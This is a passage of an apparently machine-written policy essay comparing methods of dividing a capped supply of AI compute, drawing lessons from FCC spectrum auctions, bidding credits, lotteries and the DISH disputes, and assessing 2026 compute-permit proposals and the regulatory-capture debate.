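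Of the three methods, auctions give officials the fewest chances to favour a particular firm. Auction rules apply to whole groups of bidders, so a firm that wants an advantage usually has to share it. If one firm lobbies to keep a competitor out, for example, other bidders benefit whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. With thousands of polluters, this free-riding might discourage firms from lobbying at all, but two or three large AI laboratories could easily share the cost.

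## Reserved shares, holding limits, discounts and lotteries

An auction gives officials few chances to favour firm D, but it leaves C short of cash and lets A use its wealth to hold C back. Governments have tried to correct such problems by adding special rules to auctions or by using lotteries instead. Most of the evidence comes from radio spectrum, where the FCC has tried nearly all of these methods and bidders have found ways around several of them.

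### Limits on holdings

A holding limit stops any firm from holding more than a set share of the permits, which reduces the advantage of size. Suppose no firm in the example may hold more than three of the ten blocks. A and B can't ask for a fourth, so the bidding stops at a price of 4, when D gives up its second block. At that price, C's 12 is just enough for three blocks.

| | No limit | Limit of three blocks |
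|---|---|---|
| Price per block | 6 | 4 |
| A keeps | 10 | 15 |
| B keeps | 6 | 12 |
| C keeps | 9 | 18 |
| D keeps | 0 | 1 |
| Treasury | 60 | 40 |
| Total | 85 | 86 |

The total rises slightly, and every firm gains at the treasury's expense. Even A and B gain, because the limit lowers the price just as an illegal agreement between them to bid for fewer blocks would. The limit also stops A from asking for six blocks to push the price too high for C. But the limit has to be about the right size, because a limit of two would leave two blocks unsold and cut the total to 66.

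In 1994 the FCC limited each mobile operator to 45 megahertz of spectrum in any one area, about a quarter of what was then available. It raised the limit in 2001 and dropped it in 2003. Since then it has reviewed deals case by case, with a "screen" at roughly a third of the suitable spectrum. The FCC looks more closely at deals that would take a firm above the screen, but it can still approve them.

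Either rule requires officials to decide whose holdings to add together. Under the old cap, a firm with a 20 per cent stake in another operator generally counted as holding that operator's spectrum. Britain faced the same question with linked firms that might bid for its 3G licences. Binmore and Klemperer designed a preliminary auction in which firms with shared owners would bid against each other until no two remaining firms were linked. They hoped it would not be needed, and it wasn't, partly because the prospect of it encouraged firms to resolve their ownership links beforehand.

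Vodafone then bought Mannesmann, a German company that had just bought Orange, so two of Britain's four mobile operators had the same owner during the auction. The government let both operators bid because Vodafone had promised to sell Orange afterwards, but barred them from sharing information or coordinating their bids.

Laboratories would raise the same questions. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each slightly exceed a limit of a quarter of the five leading laboratories' combined compute. If a regulator counted Google and Anthropic as one holder because of Google's investment, they would have nearly half. The regulator would also have to decide whether renting chips to a laboratory gives the owner influence over it. A low threshold for counting stakes might cut Anthropic off from investors it needs, while a high one would let a rich company build up influence over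 several laboratories.

### Reserved shares for newcomers

Governments can also reserve some permits for newcomers, so that incumbents can't outbid them. If the government reserves three blocks in the example, C and D bid for them only against each other. The price stops rising just above 4, where C can no longer afford a third block, so C gets two and D gets one. A and B share the other seven. The total value is 84, 1 less than in the open auction, because D puts one block to a use worth 5, whereas A or B would have put it to a use worth 6.

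C could already buy two blocks here, so the reserve doesn't help it get more. The reserve does help when incumbents try to keep C out. When A pushed the price up to 6.1, C was left with one block and the total fell to 80. A can't push up the price of reserved blocks, because it isn't allowed to bid for them. If A and B would otherwise have received every permit free and refused to sell, the reserve would raise the total from 75 to 84.

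Britain reserved the largest of its five 3G licences for a newcomer, because officials doubted that newcomers would want a smaller one. TIW paid about £4.4 billion for it, £1.6 billion less than Vodafone paid for a slightly smaller licence that incumbents could bid for. The saving went to a rich firm, since TIW's main owner, Hutchison, was ready to spend another £5 billion on building a service, according to the South China Morning Post's *Ringing tills*. Within about ten weeks of the auction, Hutchison sold 35 per cent of its holding to two other phone companies at a price that valued the licence at about £6 billion.

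The British reserve still achieved its main purpose. Hutchison opened its network, Three, in 2003 and competed with the older operators for more than twenty years before merging it with Vodafone's British business in 2025. A reserve can therefore bring in a lasting competitor, but this one was open to any bidder new to the British market, whether or not it needed help.

In 1995 and 1996 the United States' FCC reserved the "C block", a quarter of the frequencies for a new generation of mobile services, for small firms, those with yearly revenue below $125 million and assets below $500 million. Musick (2005) examined the results for the Congressional Budget Office in *Small Bidders in License Auctions for Wireless Personal Communications Services*.

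The rules let larger companies supply up to 85 per cent of a small bidder's equity, since few small firms could build a mobile network with their own money. Critics said that this made some bidders fronts for big companies, and that these bidders raised prices for the real small firms. After five years, winners could sell their licences to large companies without a penalty. By autumn 2004, well over half of the potential coverage from licences reserved in a 1996–97 sale had passed to larger firms. Musick concluded that the preferences had not led to widespread or lasting participation by small businesses.

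Firm D would have the same reason to sell. It could buy its reserved block for about 4 and sell it to A for 6. That would bring the total back to 85, but A would then hold a block the government had meant for a newcomer. A longer ban on such sales would prevent this, but D would then have to keep the block even if it turned out to be bad at using it.

### Payment by instalments

The FCC also let winners of the C block pay over time. If C in the example could do this, it would buy three blocks at 6 each, paying 12 immediately and the remaining 6 out of the 30 the blocks earn. The total would then be 88, the best possible, provided C could pay the remainder.

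Instalments also encourage firms to bid too much. Suppose a block will turn out to be worth either 16 or nothing, with equal chances. A firm that has to pay in full will bid up to 8. If it pays a tenth now and can walk away from the rest, it pays the other nine tenths only when the block is worth 16. Its expected profit from a bid of *b* is

0.5 × (16 − 0.9*b*) − 0.1*b* = 8 − 0.55*b*,

so it will bid up to about 14.5. The firm most willing to gamble with the government's money can then outbid a careful firm with a better plan.

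The C-block terms were similar. As the FCC described them in 1998, winners could pay 90 per cent of the price over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. Bids came to more than $10 billion, but financial analysts soon thought the licences were worth far less, and many winners couldn't raise the money they needed. In March 1997 the FCC suspended the payments. That autumn, *Installment Payment Financing for Personal Communications Services (PCS) Licensees* (1997) gave the winners several options, including returning spectrum.

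NextWave, the largest winner, had bid $4.7 billion. It filed for bankruptcy in 1998, and the FCC cancelled its licences in January 2000. A year later the agency resold them for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *Court backs NextWave over FCC*. But NextWave sued, and in January 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* that bankruptcy law barred the FCC from revoking the licences for non-payment. The agency had argued that it had good regulatory reasons, but Justice Scalia called its approach a "policy preference" for selling on credit and cancelling licences after a default, eWeek reported.

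NextWave thus kept the licences, although it had failed to pay the price it owed for them and other companies had offered more than three times as much. In a 2004 settlement, it returned some of them to be auctioned again, and larger operators obtained others.

Delays in the C block also hurt mobile customers. All the spectrum in the two large blocks without small-firm preferences was available for use within months, but C block winners returned licences covering a third of the potential service, and court disputes held up many others for years. Musick cites estimates that consumers lost nearly $40 billion because of the delay. When the FCC sold the returned licences in 1999, it required full payment and divided many into smaller pieces. None of the small firms that won licences in that sale failed to meet its obligations, though it is hard to know which change helped more.

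Officials could instead charge a share of revenue, so that C would owe little if its plans failed. In an American experiment with oil leases, companies bid the percentage of revenue they would pay the government. Speculators bid very high percentages and then left most of the fields undeveloped. In Binmore and Klemperer's example, a winner that owes 80 per cent of its revenue will develop a field only if the oil is worth more than five times what it costs to produce. A laboratory that owed a large share of its revenue would likewise leave useful compute idle.

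Compute permits offer a simpler solution because they need not last as long as a radio licence. If the government sold them every three months, C's three blocks, at 6 a year each, would cost it 4.5 each quarter. Its 12 would cover the first two quarters even if customers paid late, and revenue could cover the rest. The total would reach 88 without a government loan. The main drawback is that C couldn't be sure of the price halfway through a long training run.

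### Discounts for small bidders

The FCC stopped offering instalments but kept bidding credits, which are percentage discounts for small firms. A firm with a 25 per cent credit that wins at a price of 100 pays 75.

In the example, a 25 per cent credit would cut C's payment to 4.5 a block at a price of 6, but C could still afford only two. A credit of one third would let C buy three for exactly 12 and raise the total to 88, but only if D didn't get the credit too. With the same credit, D could bid up to 7.5 for a block worth 5 to it. D would win one block, the price would rise slightly above 6, and C would drop back to two. The total would be 84, the same as with the reserve.

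In the auctions that Musick studied, credits reduced the government's revenue by a little over 2 per cent, and small bidders seldom used them to beat larger ones. Credits had a larger effect in an auction that ran from November 2014 to January 2015, in which the FCC offered a 25 per cent credit to firms whose revenue had averaged no more than $15 million a year. Two new companies with almost no revenue, Northstar and SNR, won 43.5 per cent of the licences for $13.3 billion and claimed credits worth $3.3 billion.

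DISH, a satellite television company with yearly revenue of more than $13 billion, owned 85 per cent of both Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless. It had provided about 98 per cent of the money for their bids, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Northstar Wireless, LLC and SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (2022). Both companies described DISH's stake as non-controlling, but the FCC examined their contracts and decided that DISH controlled them. Neither company could pay an employee more than $200,000 a year without DISH's permission, and DISH was to build and run their networks. Each had one 30-day period in which it could sell itself to DISH at a guaranteed profit. If it declined, it would owe billions of dollars within two years and have almost no means of paying. The two companies had also bid in tandem instead of competing.

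In August 2015 the FCC refused the credits. The companies then owed the full price, as they would have if they had never asked for a discount, so they lost little by claiming it. They paid for about 500 licences and defaulted on 197, for which they had bid $3.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Wireless Services (AWS-3) Spectrum* (2025) reports that those defaults brought interim penalties of about $516 million.

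The courts agreed that DISH controlled both companies, but in 2017 they told the FCC to let the companies rewrite their contracts. The FCC found the new contracts no better, and the dispute ended when the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2023. By then the FCC's power to hold auctions had expired, and Congress had to pass a law before the FCC could sell the licences again.

Most of the 200 licences in the FCC's auction of June 2026 came from those defaults. Verizon, T-Mobile and AT&T won 194 of them, and Verizon alone spent $3.16 billion of the $3.57 billion total, according to Telecompetitor's *FCC announces winners of its recent spectrum auction*. The FCC's *Auction 113* (2026) lists only $541,250 in bidding credits. So a discount meant for small firms helped keep valuable frequencies idle for eleven years, and nearly all of them then went to the three largest operators.

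Small companies had already suffered in the original auction. RCR Wireless' *Dish-backed firms lose $3.3 billion in bidding credits, FCC confirms* reports a critic's complaint that the two firms had used their discounts to outbid real local providers from Nebraska to Vermont. DISH's chairman replied that the decision was a setback for an emerging competitor. He had a point, since DISH was much smaller than Verizon in mobile service, but the credits were for small companies, not for any company competing with the biggest operators.

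A laboratory backed by Google or Microsoft would be just as hard to classify. It might run its research independently but depend on its backer for nearly all its chips and funding. Officials could avoid some of the trouble by checking eligibility before an auction and by fining firms that make false claims.

### Lotteries

In a lottery, A's money and D's connections don't improve either firm's chances. Congress let the FCC use lotteries from 1981, although economists had by then been recommending auctions for thirty years. Hazlett's *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* attributes the long delay before auctions partly to regulators' interest in influencing broadcasting.

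In the smaller mobile telephone markets, the FCC replaced hearings with lotteries. It had reserved one of the two licences in each market for the local telephone company, so the lotteries were mainly for the other. Applying was cheap and a licence could be worth millions, so new companies prepared nearly identical applications for anyone who paid a fee. Lotteries attracted almost half a million applications in all. In 1989 a group of dentists won the licence for Cape Cod and soon sold it to Southwestern Bell, a large telephone company, for about $41 million.

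An open lottery for compute would attract the same people. With $60 billion a year of permits to win and applications costing $10,000 each, speculators could file six million before the average application stopped being profitable. Preparing that many would cost as much as the permits are worth, and C would have almost no chance of winning. It would have to buy its blocks from the winners and would again run out of cash after buying two. The result would be much like an auction, except that the treasury would get nothing.

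A lottery does better with few applicants. Suppose the government reserves three blocks for C and D, draws lots for each one separately, and lets the winners resell. C has a seven in eight chance of winning at least one free block, and if it does, it can afford to buy any others it needs. D sells whatever it wins. The total is 88 if C wins anything and 85 if it doesn't, for an average of about 87.6. That is better than auctioning the same reserve, but the treasury gives up the revenue, and D makes 9 on average by selling blocks it got for free.

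The hard part of a lottery is limiting the number of applicants. Officials could admit only those with the staff and money to run a data centre, but C might fail that test, and D would have a reason to lobby over it. Requiring a large refundable deposit would leave less to officials' judgment but would again favour rich applicants. Banning resale would deter speculators, but an unlucky draw would then leave blocks with firms that had little use for them.

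### Short terms and rules against hoarding

Whichever method the government uses, a firm may hold permits without using them, to sell later or to keep them from a rival. Short permit terms limit how long it can do this and weaken incumbents' advantage.

The cost is that firms have less reason to invest. Suppose a data centre for one block costs 12 to build, its chips last five years, and it earns 5 a year after paying for its permit. With a five-year permit it earns 25, so it is well worth building. With annual permits and an even chance of renewal each year, it can expect to earn only

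5 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) ≈ 9.7,

and nobody would build it. The chance of renewal would have to be above about 62 per cent. Large firms can bear this risk more easily than C, because A can move chips between sites or wait for the next sale.

Staggered terms would be a reasonable compromise. If permits lasted five years and a fifth of them expired each year, a newcomer could bid for two blocks every year, while a firm that had just won a block could plan for the life of its chips. American mobile licences, with their long terms and expected renewal, give holders much more security.

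A use-it-or-lose-it rule instead lets a firm keep its permit as long as it uses it. The FCC requires mobile operators to build networks by certain dates, and DISH is again an example. When T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020, DISH agreed to become a fourth national operator and bought some of Sprint's business and licences. In May 2025 the FCC's chairman questioned whether EchoStar, by then DISH's owner, was meeting its obligations. Advanced Television's *EchoStar avoids financial default* (2025) reported that SpaceX had complained that EchoStar wasn't using some of its frequencies. Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar Makes Interest Payments, Avoiding Default* reported that the chairman accused DISH of "sitting on" spectrum, while the company maintained that it had met its obligations.

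EchoStar then sold licences worth $40 billion to AT&T and SpaceX. In 2026 a federal judge released DISH from its promise to run a national network, as Law360's *Dish Freed From 5G Network Commitment* reported. The pressure probably did move idle frequencies to companies that would use them. But EchoStar received billions for licences it was supposed to be at risk of losing, SpaceX got frequencies it had complained about, and customers lost the fourth network DISH had promised.

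Such a rule would be even harder to apply to compute. Here too, a laboratory could satisfy it by running pointless jobs, and one with unused permits may be saving them for a large training run. The rule also wouldn't stop A from buying blocks to keep them from C, because A has some use for up to nine. And if the cap is meant to slow dangerous AI, an idle permit doesn't harm that aim, and forcing its owner to use it or hand it over would only increase the amount of computing.

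### How much judgment each device brings back

Devices that leave more to officials' judgment give D more to lobby for. The table lists the devices by how much judgment they require, starting with the least.

| Device | What a law can fix in advance | What officials still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Short terms | The expiry date | Almost nothing |
| Open lottery | The draw and the deposit | Whether several applicants are really one |
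| Fixed holding limit | The number of blocks | Whose holdings to add together |
| Reserved shares and discounts | The number of blocks or the percentage | Whether a newcomer is independent and needs help |
| Instalments | The payment dates | Whether to be lenient with a firm that can't pay |
| Use-it-or-lose-it rules | The deadline | Whether the use is real and the excuses are good |

The order is rough, and the details of a rule can change its place. A lottery that admits only "capable" firms belongs near the bottom. Instalments would need far less judgment if permits lapsed automatically after a missed payment and bankruptcy law allowed it. Reserves and discounts come below holding limits because officials must look into a firm's finances as well as its owners, and because a firm that successfully disguises itself can gain billions. Officials can also take back discretion that a fixed rule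 had removed, as the FCC did when it replaced its spectrum cap with case-by-case review.

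## How published proposals would divide AI compute

Three proposals from 2026 would use tradable permits to divide computing power for AI. Under Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, governments would auction the permits. Joel Christoph's proposal would require riskier laboratories to hold more permits for the same amount of computing. Bornstein and Bedi's would give free permits to companies that run models for customers.

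### Plan A's auctions

In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race each other to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to *Introducing Plan A*, an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments trace existing chips, move them into data centres that the other side can inspect, and tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers. Companies such as Anthropic and Alibaba keep training models in those data centres, below a ceiling on capability that both countries raise together.

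The permits are meant instead to restrain economic growth. If one of two equal economies grew by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent, the first would be nine times as large after ten years and could easily overpower the second. The governments in the scenario therefore limit the growth of both robots and compute to fourfold a year. Rodriguez and Cox describe a limit of one doubling a year, which may refer to the whole economy. In 2032 the American cap is 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000. According to the blog post *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, governments auction the permits and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

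Auctions favour firms with money, but under a cap that quadruples every year, a firm that was large at the start would have to keep winning auctions to stay large. If firms kept permits for the machines they already had, those permits would cover a quarter of the cap after one year and a sixteenth after two.

Plan A also requires companies to publish their AI research, and predicts that dozens of companies around the world will catch up with the leaders as a result. Publication would help a newcomer that has money but no good methods, but it would hurt firm C, whose only advantage is its methods. If A and B copied those methods and each block became worth 1 more to them, the price would rise to just above 6, and C's 12 would buy one block instead of two.

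Officials would still have some power to choose winners, because they would decide which customers get a licence to receive chips. A firm without a licence could win permits at auction but have no chips to use them on. Ordinary buyers might eventually need permits too. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains that if consumer hardware production seemed likely to roughly double, Plan A's designers would consider a separate cap-and-trade system for it, or a redesign that made consumer chips useless for training AI.

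### Splitting the cap between countries

Before anyone could hold an auction, the United States and China would have to agree on how many permits each country gets, and no rule is obviously acceptable to both. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so dividing permits by population would give it about 80 per cent of the two countries' total. Dividing them by current holdings would favour the United States. Five American companies own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute, so China could claim at most 29 per cent.

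China already has several times as many industrial robots as the United States, so Washington would probably want current holdings to count for chips but not for robots. A single deal could let each country keep its lead in one of the two, though each would have to accept second place in a technology it considers vital. Negotiators could leave robots until a year or two after the main agreement, since a robot cap matters less while there are few robots.

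Letting the United States and China increase their compute at the same rate is grandfathering between countries, because each country's allowance depends on how much it started with. If the United States started with 5 units of compute and China with 1, fourfold annual growth would widen the gap from 4 units to 16 after one year and 64 after two. China might accept this if it expected to fall even further behind without a deal.

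Trade in an ordinary permit market would make the initial division of permits less important. If China received most of the permits, American laboratories could buy them. But they would pay China enormous sums every year, and China could refuse to sell whenever relations deteriorated. A treaty that banned permit trade between countries would avoid this dependence, but the initial division would then determine where the computing took place.

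Other countries would have little say in the division. *Introducing Plan A* describes them as observers who don't quite have a vote. In return for following the rules, they would get some data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth.

Critics also object that Plan A has no procedure for deciding which uses of compute to permit. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Chinese and American leaders threaten and shout at each other over a training practice until China agrees to ban it if the United States does too. Practices end up banned everywhere if most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider them unsafe. Members of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, agreed in advance how to settle their disputes. The lack of a procedure matters more under Plan A because each side deliberately leaves its AI data centres open to destruction by the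 other, to deter cheating. A government might reasonably want to know what counts as cheating before agreeing to expose its data centres in this way.

A member of the team replied that they had debated how much structure to specify and would welcome a better design. The member thought open research and the mutual threat would be a big improvement on the present even if governments settled everything else case by case. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, also wrote the day after the scenario's release that a lot of work remained. The reply is fairly convincing for bans on training methods, which governments can negotiate as they come up, but less so for permits, because governments must set the number for sale before the auction starts.

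### Risk-weighted permits

Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposed in February 2026 that the number of permits a laboratory needs should depend on how safe it is. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute for them. Independent evaluations would then inform a multiplier for each developer:

permits required = compute used × risk multiplier.

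Christoph gives no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose C has ample cash, and the regulator gives A a multiplier of 1.5 because its safeguards are weak, while B and C each get 1. A now needs three permits to run two blocks.

| | Blocks, all multipliers 1 | Firm keeps | Blocks, A's multiplier 1.5 | Firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 4 | 8.7 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 3 | 14 |
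| Total blocks | 10 | | 9 | |
| Price per permit | 6 | | 5.33 | |
| Total value | 88 | | 79 | |

The price falls to 5.33 because A's third block is worth 8 and would need 1.5 permits, which comes to 5.33 per permit. A loses two blocks but B gains only one, because A uses three permits to run its remaining two.

The change reduces total value by 9 and removes two of A's blocks, so it is worth making only if each of those blocks carries an expected harm of more than 4.5 to everyone else. If the expected harm were 3 per block, a multiplier of 1.5 would do more damage than it prevented. The regulator therefore needs a decent estimate of how much harm A might do, beyond knowing that A is less safe than B.

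Multipliers below 1 would also loosen the cap on computing. If every laboratory earned a multiplier of 0.5, ten permits would cover 20 blocks, more than the 15 in use before the cap. This would be fine if the evaluations were right, since the point is to limit risk, but firms could also expand their computing by persuading the evaluators.

Christoph doesn't specify who would convert a firm's evaluation into a multiplier. Firm A would gain 7 a year if its multiplier returned to 1, while B and C would together lose 4.7, so all three would lobby. Firm D would benefit most from a friendly official. With a multiplier of 0.5, it could bid up to 10 for each permit to run a block worth 5 to it, and outbid incumbents that would use the compute more productively.

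Even an honest evaluator would tend to favour large firms, because much of the cost of testing and security doesn't depend on how much compute a firm uses. At a permit price of 6, cutting a multiplier from 1.5 to 1 saves 3 a year for a firm with one block and 12 for a firm with four. If the necessary safety work cost 5 a year, only the larger firm would profit from it. That may still be good for safety, since the larger firm has more compute to misuse.

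Christoph compares the proposal with bank capital rules, which require banks to hold more capital against riskier assets. The Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate many of their risk weights, and similar banks arrived at very different weights. Regulators later agreed on a floor, so that a bank's own models can't cut its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard calculation. A compute regulator could likewise publish a minimum multiplier.

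### What to do with the money

Christoph would spend auction revenue on auditors, testing facilities and safety research that benefits everyone, especially in countries that lack them. Those countries would depend less on American or Chinese assurances about what a model can do. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. Safety research is a natural use for the money, since safety researchers can rarely bid much for compute themselves.

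Plan A's dividend would be far larger than any of this. The $60 billion in the example would give each American only about $176. If the American government sold all 80 million robot permits in one year at $200,000 each, it would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for every American, close to the scenario's 2032 dividend of $45,000. In *Introducing Plan A*, the payments start later and lower, at $25,000 in 2033, but reach $1.6 million in 2035. Plan A's payments depend on extraordinary economic growth, which Rodriguez and Cox's summary puts at about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33.

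A dividend would give voters a reason to defend the auctions against companies that wanted free permits. Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs in 2036–37, so most people would rely on the dividend for their income. But voters wouldn't necessarily defend a tight cap. If C had ample cash, raising the cap in the example from 10 blocks to 14 would lower the price only from 6 to 5, so revenue would rise from 60 to 70. Voters who received the money would want the larger cap, as would every bidder. Spending the revenue on auditors instead would avoid giving voters this incentive, but it would win the system fewer supporters.

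### Free allowances for running models

Bornstein and Bedi, whose cap covers only the running of models for customers, would charge nothing for permits because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without a cap. They adapt the benchmarking formula from carbon markets:

allowances = output × benchmark × assistance factor.

Output here means the number of operations a company performs. The benchmark is the electricity an operation should take, and the assistance factor is a number, normally 1, that the governing body sets for each company. The number of operations a company may run is its allowances divided by the electricity its own chips need per operation.

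Suppose A's nine blocks need 20 per cent more electricity than the benchmark and B's six need 20 per cent less. A may run 9 ÷ 1.2 = 7.5 blocks, B may run 6 ÷ 0.8 = 7.5, and C again gets nothing. This is a large shift towards the firm with more efficient chips, but the total allowed is still 15 blocks. To enforce a cap of ten, the regulator would need a stricter benchmark or a correction factor like the EU's.

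Using operations as the measure of output also weakens the reward for efficiency. Bornstein and Bedi admire DeepSeek, a Chinese company that nearly matched the leading models by finding ways to do less computing. But this formula would halve the measured output of a company that answered the same questions with half the operations. The company could sell its spare allowances until the regulator updated its allocation, and would then receive about half as many. The benchmark mainly rewards new chips that use less electricity per operation, and rich firms can usually buy those first.

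The assistance factor would bring back official discretion. Bornstein and Bedi suggest raising it for companies that use clean energy and lowering it for those that behave like monopolists or have broken the rules. Raising A's factor from 1 to 1.1 would give it another three quarters of a block, worth 4.5 a year at a price of 6. Because the factor multiplies output, a higher one would give D nothing until it had some output.

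The paper's main theorem says that companies use less compute under cap-and-trade than without it. It describes a company that wants to reduce its model's errors but has to pay for computing. If the company uses *x* units, its errors are 1/*x*ᵏ, where *k* measures how quickly errors fall as computing increases, and each unit costs *a*. Without a cap, the company does best by using

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k* + 1)).

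If it also has to give up an allowance worth *b* for every unit, its best choice becomes

*x* = (*k*/(*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k* + 1)).

The second amount is smaller whenever *b* is above zero. For example, if *k* and *a* are both 1, an allowance price of 3 cuts the company's use from 1 unit to 0.5.

The theorem is correct, but it adds little to the fact that a company buys less of something when the price goes up. It takes the allowance price as given, assumes the company can always find a trading partner, and covers a single year. It also assumes that a company's allocation doesn't depend on how much it uses, which conflicts with the formula. If one more operation this year earned the company an allowance for one more operation later, the future allowance would be worth about as much as the one it used. The effective price would then be close to zero, and the company would go back to using almost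 1 unit. Bornstein and Bedi mention the EU's practice of averaging output over two years and adjusting allocations only after a change of 15 per cent. That would remove the reward for small increases but not for large ones.

The theorem doesn't support the claimed benefit to small firms either, because it includes no rivals and doesn't distinguish large companies from small ones. In the numerical example, the company scores −2 without a cap and −4 + 3*F* with one, where *F* is its free allocation. It gains from the cap if it receives more than two thirds of a unit free, whatever its size. A newcomer that receives nothing falls from −2 to −4. Bornstein and Bedi argue separately that small, efficient companies could sell their surplus allowances, but a company must first receive some. The system would cover only companies above a certain amount of computing, so the smallest firms and most university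 groups would have no allowances to sell, though they also wouldn't have to buy any.

The proposal might most benefit laboratories that use much of their compute internally. Gan calculates from one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. A cap on running models for customers would not restrict most of that laboratory's computing. Gan also quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", which suggests that chips freed by such a cap could move into training. This would be a loophole in Bornstein and Bedi's system, and it could worsen the problem for a regulator worried about dangerous models.

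### Differences from carbon and spectrum

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a power station or a cement works, so trading allowances doesn't change the total harm and regulators needn't care who buys them. But if a careful laboratory sells compute permits to a careless one, the danger can increase even if total compute stays under the cap. Christoph accepts that compute is not the same as harm, and would keep other rules alongside the permits, such as incident reporting. Risk weights are meant to fix the problem within the permit market, but they work only as well as the evaluations behind them.

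Firms can also do more with the same permit as algorithms improve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, firms under a fixed cap of ten blocks could do work in the second year that would have needed 60 blocks in the first. To cancel this out, the cap would have to fall by 83 per cent a year, compared with 4.3 per cent for the EU's carbon cap.

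A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress as well, because researchers need compute to test ideas. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Gan's model assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it. If every use shrank equally, the cap in the example would cut research compute by a third, which under that assumption would slow research by about 18 per cent. So a cap would delay progress, but by less than the size of the cut suggests. In Plan A, governments respond by discouraging some algorithmic research and letting most progress come from larger training runs, which inspectors can see.

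Algorithmic progress also makes it harder to decide who needs a permit. Kaplan reports that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. If Christoph's regulator had set the threshold for high-stakes runs at 10²⁶ operations and ignored other signs of capability, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have needed permits.

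A compute permit is useless without chips, just as a spectrum licence is useless without transmitters. When the operator Three opened in Britain, its customers could use an older operator's network wherever Three had no coverage. C would also need to rent chips, possibly from the firms it wanted to compete with. Chips may not be very scarce, though, because a cap that limits use leaves some idle. In the example, A and B had chips for 15 blocks and would run about eight between them, so they could easily supply C's two. Gan notes that Anthropic warns investors that it could end up holding leased equipment poorly suited to its needs. Owners would want to rent out idle chips unless they cared more about keeping C out of the market. The regulator could require them to offer those chips to any permit holder at a published price.

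The number of buyers depends on the proposal. Christoph's market would include only developers of high-stakes models, perhaps five or ten firms, so firm A could easily move the price. Bornstein and Bedi's market would also include large companies that mainly run models for customers. Plan A's market could have dozens of AI companies by the 2030s if the plan's publication rules worked, but it would start with the few that exist now.

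States also have military uses for compute, and they are unlikely to bid for it like everyone else. American government agencies, including the armed forces, get their radio frequencies from a separate office, outside the FCC's auctions. Suppose the state likewise took two of the ten blocks before the auction. C would drop from two blocks to one as soon as the price rose slightly above 6. A would then hold four of the remaining eight blocks, B three and C one. C would lose a block it values at 10, while A and B together would lose only one, worth 6.

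Military rivalry also makes cheating more attractive under a compute cap than under an emissions cap, because hidden chips might give a country a weapon, while hidden emissions only save a factory money. *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate that inspectors could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Epoch AI thinks 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be 240,000, about a seventh of OpenAI's compute at the time. Plan A's designers calculate that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with so few. If they are right, a permit system could tolerate some hidden chips, but not if it lasted for generations.

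### The charge of regulatory capture

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside frontier laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A laboratory might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has bent regulation to serve its own interests.

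Amodei's plan wouldn't divide up a fixed amount of compute, so it would give incumbents neither free permits nor scarcity rent. Compliance costs could still protect them. If evaluators and tests cost every frontier laboratory $1 billion a year, A would hardly notice, but C would have to spend a twelfth of its cash. Small firms would be exempt while they stayed well behind the frontier, but they would have to start paying just as they began to threaten the leaders.

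The waiting period, by contrast, partly favors laboratories that are behind, because they can keep working and narrow the gap while the leader waits. They would have to wait too once they reached the same point, so they might not keep all of their gains.

Sacks could point out that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, supported Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown in September. Competitors who all want the same limit may be hoping for something like a legal cartel. They may also all believe the technology is dangerous, and their support is consistent with either motive. Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because it held Anthropic back without binding its rivals, but six weeks is a fairly small sacrifice.

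People outside the laboratories share some of Sacks's concern. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that any preparation for slowing AI avoid creating a regulator that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. It also proposes rules that don't put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage, as a purely voluntary slowdown would.

Plan A expects the leading AI companies to oppose it strongly. It would make them publish their methods and bid for permits, while Amodei's plan would require neither. Sacks's charge of capture would therefore be easier to judge if a government proposed a cap and the companies had to say how they wanted it divided. If a company supported a cap with free permits based on past use but opposed the same cap with an auction, that would give the charge some support. A company that accepted the auction would be agreeing to pay for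 permits that its competitors could also buy.
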